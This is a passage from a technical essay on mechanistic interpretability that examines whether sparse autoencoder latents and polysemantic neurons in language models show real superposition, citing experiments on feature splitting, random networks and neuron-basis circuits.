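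Random rotation explains these neurons poorly, because the 50 best neurons in a layer detected compound words better than the 50 best directions from a random set of axes. But the study doesn't establish superposition either. Gurnee and colleagues say a conclusive demonstration requires counting more features than neurons, and they probed for only 21 compound words, while the smallest model has about 12,000 neurons.

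Instead, they argue that the features must outnumber the neurons. GPT-3, for example, has 5 million neurons and probably stores information about more people than that. This is plausible, but a network could represent many people as combinations of fewer shared features, such as a profession and a nationality. Gurnee and colleagues raise the same problem for their probes, since a feature such as "living female soccer player" might need three neurons only because it combines three features that each have their own neuron.

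### More latents than features

An SAE can make a similar mistake and return a separate latent for a combination of features. Consider a layer with two neurons and two features, "dog nose" and "metal pole", each either 0 or 1. Each feature has its own axis, so there is no superposition. Two latents, one per feature, reconstruct every state perfectly, but an SAE with three latents can do so with a smaller sparsity penalty. One latent is active for a dog nose without a pole, another for a pole without a dog nose, and the third, with direction (0.71, 0.71), for both together.

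| Features present | L1 penalty, two latents | L1 penalty, three latents |
|---|---|---|
| Dog nose only | *λ* | *λ* |
| Metal pole only | *λ* | *λ* |
| Both | 2*λ* | 1.41*λ* |

All three latents are easy to describe, and they outnumber the neurons. A researcher who took them for the network's features would conclude that the layer was in superposition. The result would be the same if the two features were rotated away from the axes, so a long list of interpretable latents doesn't rule out rotation.

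Real SAEs divide features more finely as they grow, which Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. Their SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64-encoded data. With 4,096 latents there were three: one mainly for letters, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. With 16,384 there were many more. One of their dictionaries had over a hundred latents for the word "the" in different contexts.

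They conjecture that the network has many similar features with directions close together, and that a small dictionary merges them. In support of this, the finer latents promote different words. A latent for "the" in mathematical prose promotes words like "denominator", while one for "the" in machine learning promotes "dataset" and "classifier". But a latent that combined a general "the" feature with a "machine learning" feature would do this too. In a one-layer model, a direction's effect on the output is roughly linear, so the sum of those two features' directions would promote the nouns that suit both. The splits therefore show that the network carries the information, but not that each finer latent is a separate feature.

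Agreement between runs gives some evidence that latents are more than artefacts. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from a different random starting point and trained a separate SAE on it. The median latent had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the other model, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Part of this gap might exist because each latent had eight times as many candidates to match than each neuron did. The agreement is incomplete, and Korznikov and colleagues cite work by Paulo and Belrose among the evidence that SAEs are highly sensitive to their settings and random starting points. If two dictionaries of the same layer differ, at least one of them isn't simply a list of the network's features.

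### Latents that are themselves mixed

An SAE can also merge features that the network represents separately. For instance, some latents blend different senses of a word. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* derives when merging is advantageous. It assumes that the true directions are all at right angles, so the layer itself has no superposition.

In its smallest case, an SAE has two latents for three concepts. Call them dog, collar and car. A clean SAE could represent dogs and cars and ignore collars. A mixed one could use a single latent for "dog and collar" and the other for cars. The clean SAE makes an error whenever a collar accompanies a dog, and the mixed one makes an error whenever a dog appears without a collar. Both make one error when a collar appears without a dog. The mixed SAE is therefore better than this clean one whenever

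P(dog and collar) > P(dog without collar),

or in other words, when more than half of the dogs wear collars. With three latents that could all be active at once, the clean solution would make no errors and there would be nothing to gain from mixing. The mixing comes from limits on the SAE, so a polysemantic latent isn't evidence that the network has run out of dimensions.

The theory assumes that every latent is an exact sum of true concepts and that there are no biases, so its thresholds may not hold for real SAEs. It can still be used to check researchers' interpretability scores, because it predicts that allowing an SAE more active latents or a larger reconstruction error makes cleaner latents possible. In 89 percent of comparisons between TopK SAEs for Gemma, a Google language model, the usual automated interpretability score moved in the opposite direction to the one predicted. A random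 score would do so in half of them. But the prediction is about the cleanest SAE possible within given limits, which training may not find. The result therefore casts doubt on the score but doesn't show how mixed the latents are.

### SAEs on random networks

If SAEs reveal features that a network has learned, they should find much less in a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models and of copies with random weights. In most copies, the random weights had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether highlighted tokens had activated the latent.

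In many settings, the scores for trained and random networks were similar. They fell to near chance only in a control that gave every token a new random embedding each time it appeared. In an earlier, similar test, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer transformer and found that its latents were much harder to interpret than those from the trained model. Model size may explain why the results differed, because Heap and colleagues also found a gap between trained and random networks in their smallest models, and it narrowed as the models grew.

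Latents in random networks mostly responded to one token or a few at every depth, while those in trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. So training does create more abstract features, but the automated scores largely fail to reflect this difference.

The random networks may really have held features in superposition, as the SAEs indicated, and this possibility matters more for the cause of polysemanticity. A Pythia model has far more tokens in its vocabulary than residual dimensions, so the token embeddings must overlap. Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers may preserve this overlap, or may even create sparse structure of their own. A random network's residual stream could then hold more features than dimensions, even though it was never trained to share dimensions to lower a loss. Finding superposition in a layer therefore does not by itself show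 that it arose because of its benefits.

### SAEs with directions close to random

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the network. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Gemma and Llama models while restricting what each SAE could learn. In one version, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. In a third, the encoder stayed random. Their main comparison gives these scores:

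| Measure | Fully trained SAEs | Restricted SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts through latents | 0.72 | 0.73 |

High scores on these measures evidently don't show that an SAE has found the network's feature directions. But in the version with movable directions, some latents may point partly towards real features. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that value. A random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.02 to that feature. Even when the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still learn when each latent should be active.

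A test with known features gives clearer evidence. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 features active at a time. They gave four types of SAE exactly 3,200 latents and the correct level of sparsity. When all features were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9 percent, so the other three didn't fail because the activations lacked information.

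When some features were much more common than others, as is likely in language, TopK SAEs recovered 43 percent of the features and the other types recovered 7 to 9 percent. Nearly all of the recovered features were the most common ones. The SAEs missed the rare features, which are the ones that should share dimensions according to the theory of superposition. Counting latents in this test would have given the right number of features, even though most of the directions were wrong.

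### Circuits made of neurons

Many researchers turned to SAEs because they believed features were spread over too many neurons to study directly. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes interpretable features as typically combining "extremely many neurons". Researchers at Transluce and Stanford tested whether this makes neurons a poor basis for tracing what a model does.

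In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits that make Llama 3.1 8B choose a verb to match its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice, kept the top ones, and set all the others to their average values. Keeping about 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each position in the sentence, left the model's preference for the correct verb almost unchanged. Circuits of SAE latents had to be about as large to do the same.

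Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because they treated the coordinates of the MLP's output, after its final matrix, as neurons. Those coordinates have no activation function of their own. When Arora and colleagues instead used the activations before that matrix, the circuits were about 100 times smaller. They closed the remaining gap with SAEs by using a better method to estimate each neuron's effect.

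The final matrix computes weighted sums of the neurons' activations, so it passes on their contribution to the rest of the model but expresses it along different axes. If a random rotation had already spread features across the neurons, moving to the output should have made little difference, rather than the factor of 100 observed. The task evidently depends on signals concentrated on relatively few neurons.

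They also traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, they found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, changing the strength of a single neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

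A small circuit doesn't guarantee monosemantic neurons here either, since each neuron may have other roles in other tasks. The results are evidence against features spread thinly over a whole layer. They are compatible with superposition in which each feature uses a handful of neurons, as "social security" seems to, and with chance overlaps on single neurons.

The comparison with SAEs is also limited because the main test covers a simple grammatical task and uses SAEs trained on the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs, but not on the MLP activations. An SAE trained on those activations might give smaller circuits than the neurons do. If it did not, there would be less reason to think that a much cleaner set of features underlies the neurons.

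### Superposition or chance overlap

Superposition and incidental polysemanticity both produce neurons with several features, but a complete and correct dictionary would distinguish them. If a layer of 100 neurons had 90 features, two of which shared a neuron with opposite signs, the dictionary would list 90 directions, each along a neuron axis, and 11 neurons would be unused. If the layer had 300 features, the dictionary would list 300 directions, and some neurons would have to respond to several features.

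The angles between the feature directions would not be enough to show whether the overlap was necessary. The two features that share a neuron point in exactly opposite directions, so the matrix of inner products *W*ᵀ*W* has no inverse. By the criterion in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the layer would count as in superposition even though it has ten more neurons than features. Only the number of features shows that the overlap was unnecessary, and SAEs can't yet supply that number. They may split the 90 features into several hundred latents, merge features that occur together, or miss rare ones.

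The spread of each direction over neurons is more informative. In the account by Lecomte and colleagues, each feature ends up on a single neuron. The Arabic latent doesn't fit that account, because it has sizeable coefficients on 27 neurons, and neither does a phrase that takes three neurons to identify. But mixing can also arise without either chance collisions or a shortage of neurons. In the decoders that Jermyn and colleagues trained at low learning rates, many neurons responded to most of the features, although there were twice as many neurons as features.

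The features that share a neuron offer another clue. The neuron closest to the Arabic latent responds to several languages, and Bricken and colleagues point out that this makes sense under superposition, since a text is rarely in two languages at once. But chance overlaps could produce the same pattern, because training may break up those between features that often occur together and leave mostly those between features that rarely do.

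Comparing separately trained networks doesn't settle whether chance collisions or superposition is the cause either. The two transformers' latents were more similar than their neurons, which suggests that the networks learned many of the same features but combined them differently on their neurons. Chance collisions would produce this pattern, but superposition could too, because the choice of which features share a neuron may hardly affect the loss, as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found when they replaced learned combinations with random ones.

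Researchers could measure how well SAEs distinguish the two cases in toy networks with known features. Some networks would have more features than neurons and others fewer, and all would have mixed neurons. If the SAEs returned similar dictionaries for both groups, a dictionary from a language model could not, by itself, show which kind of mixing the model has.
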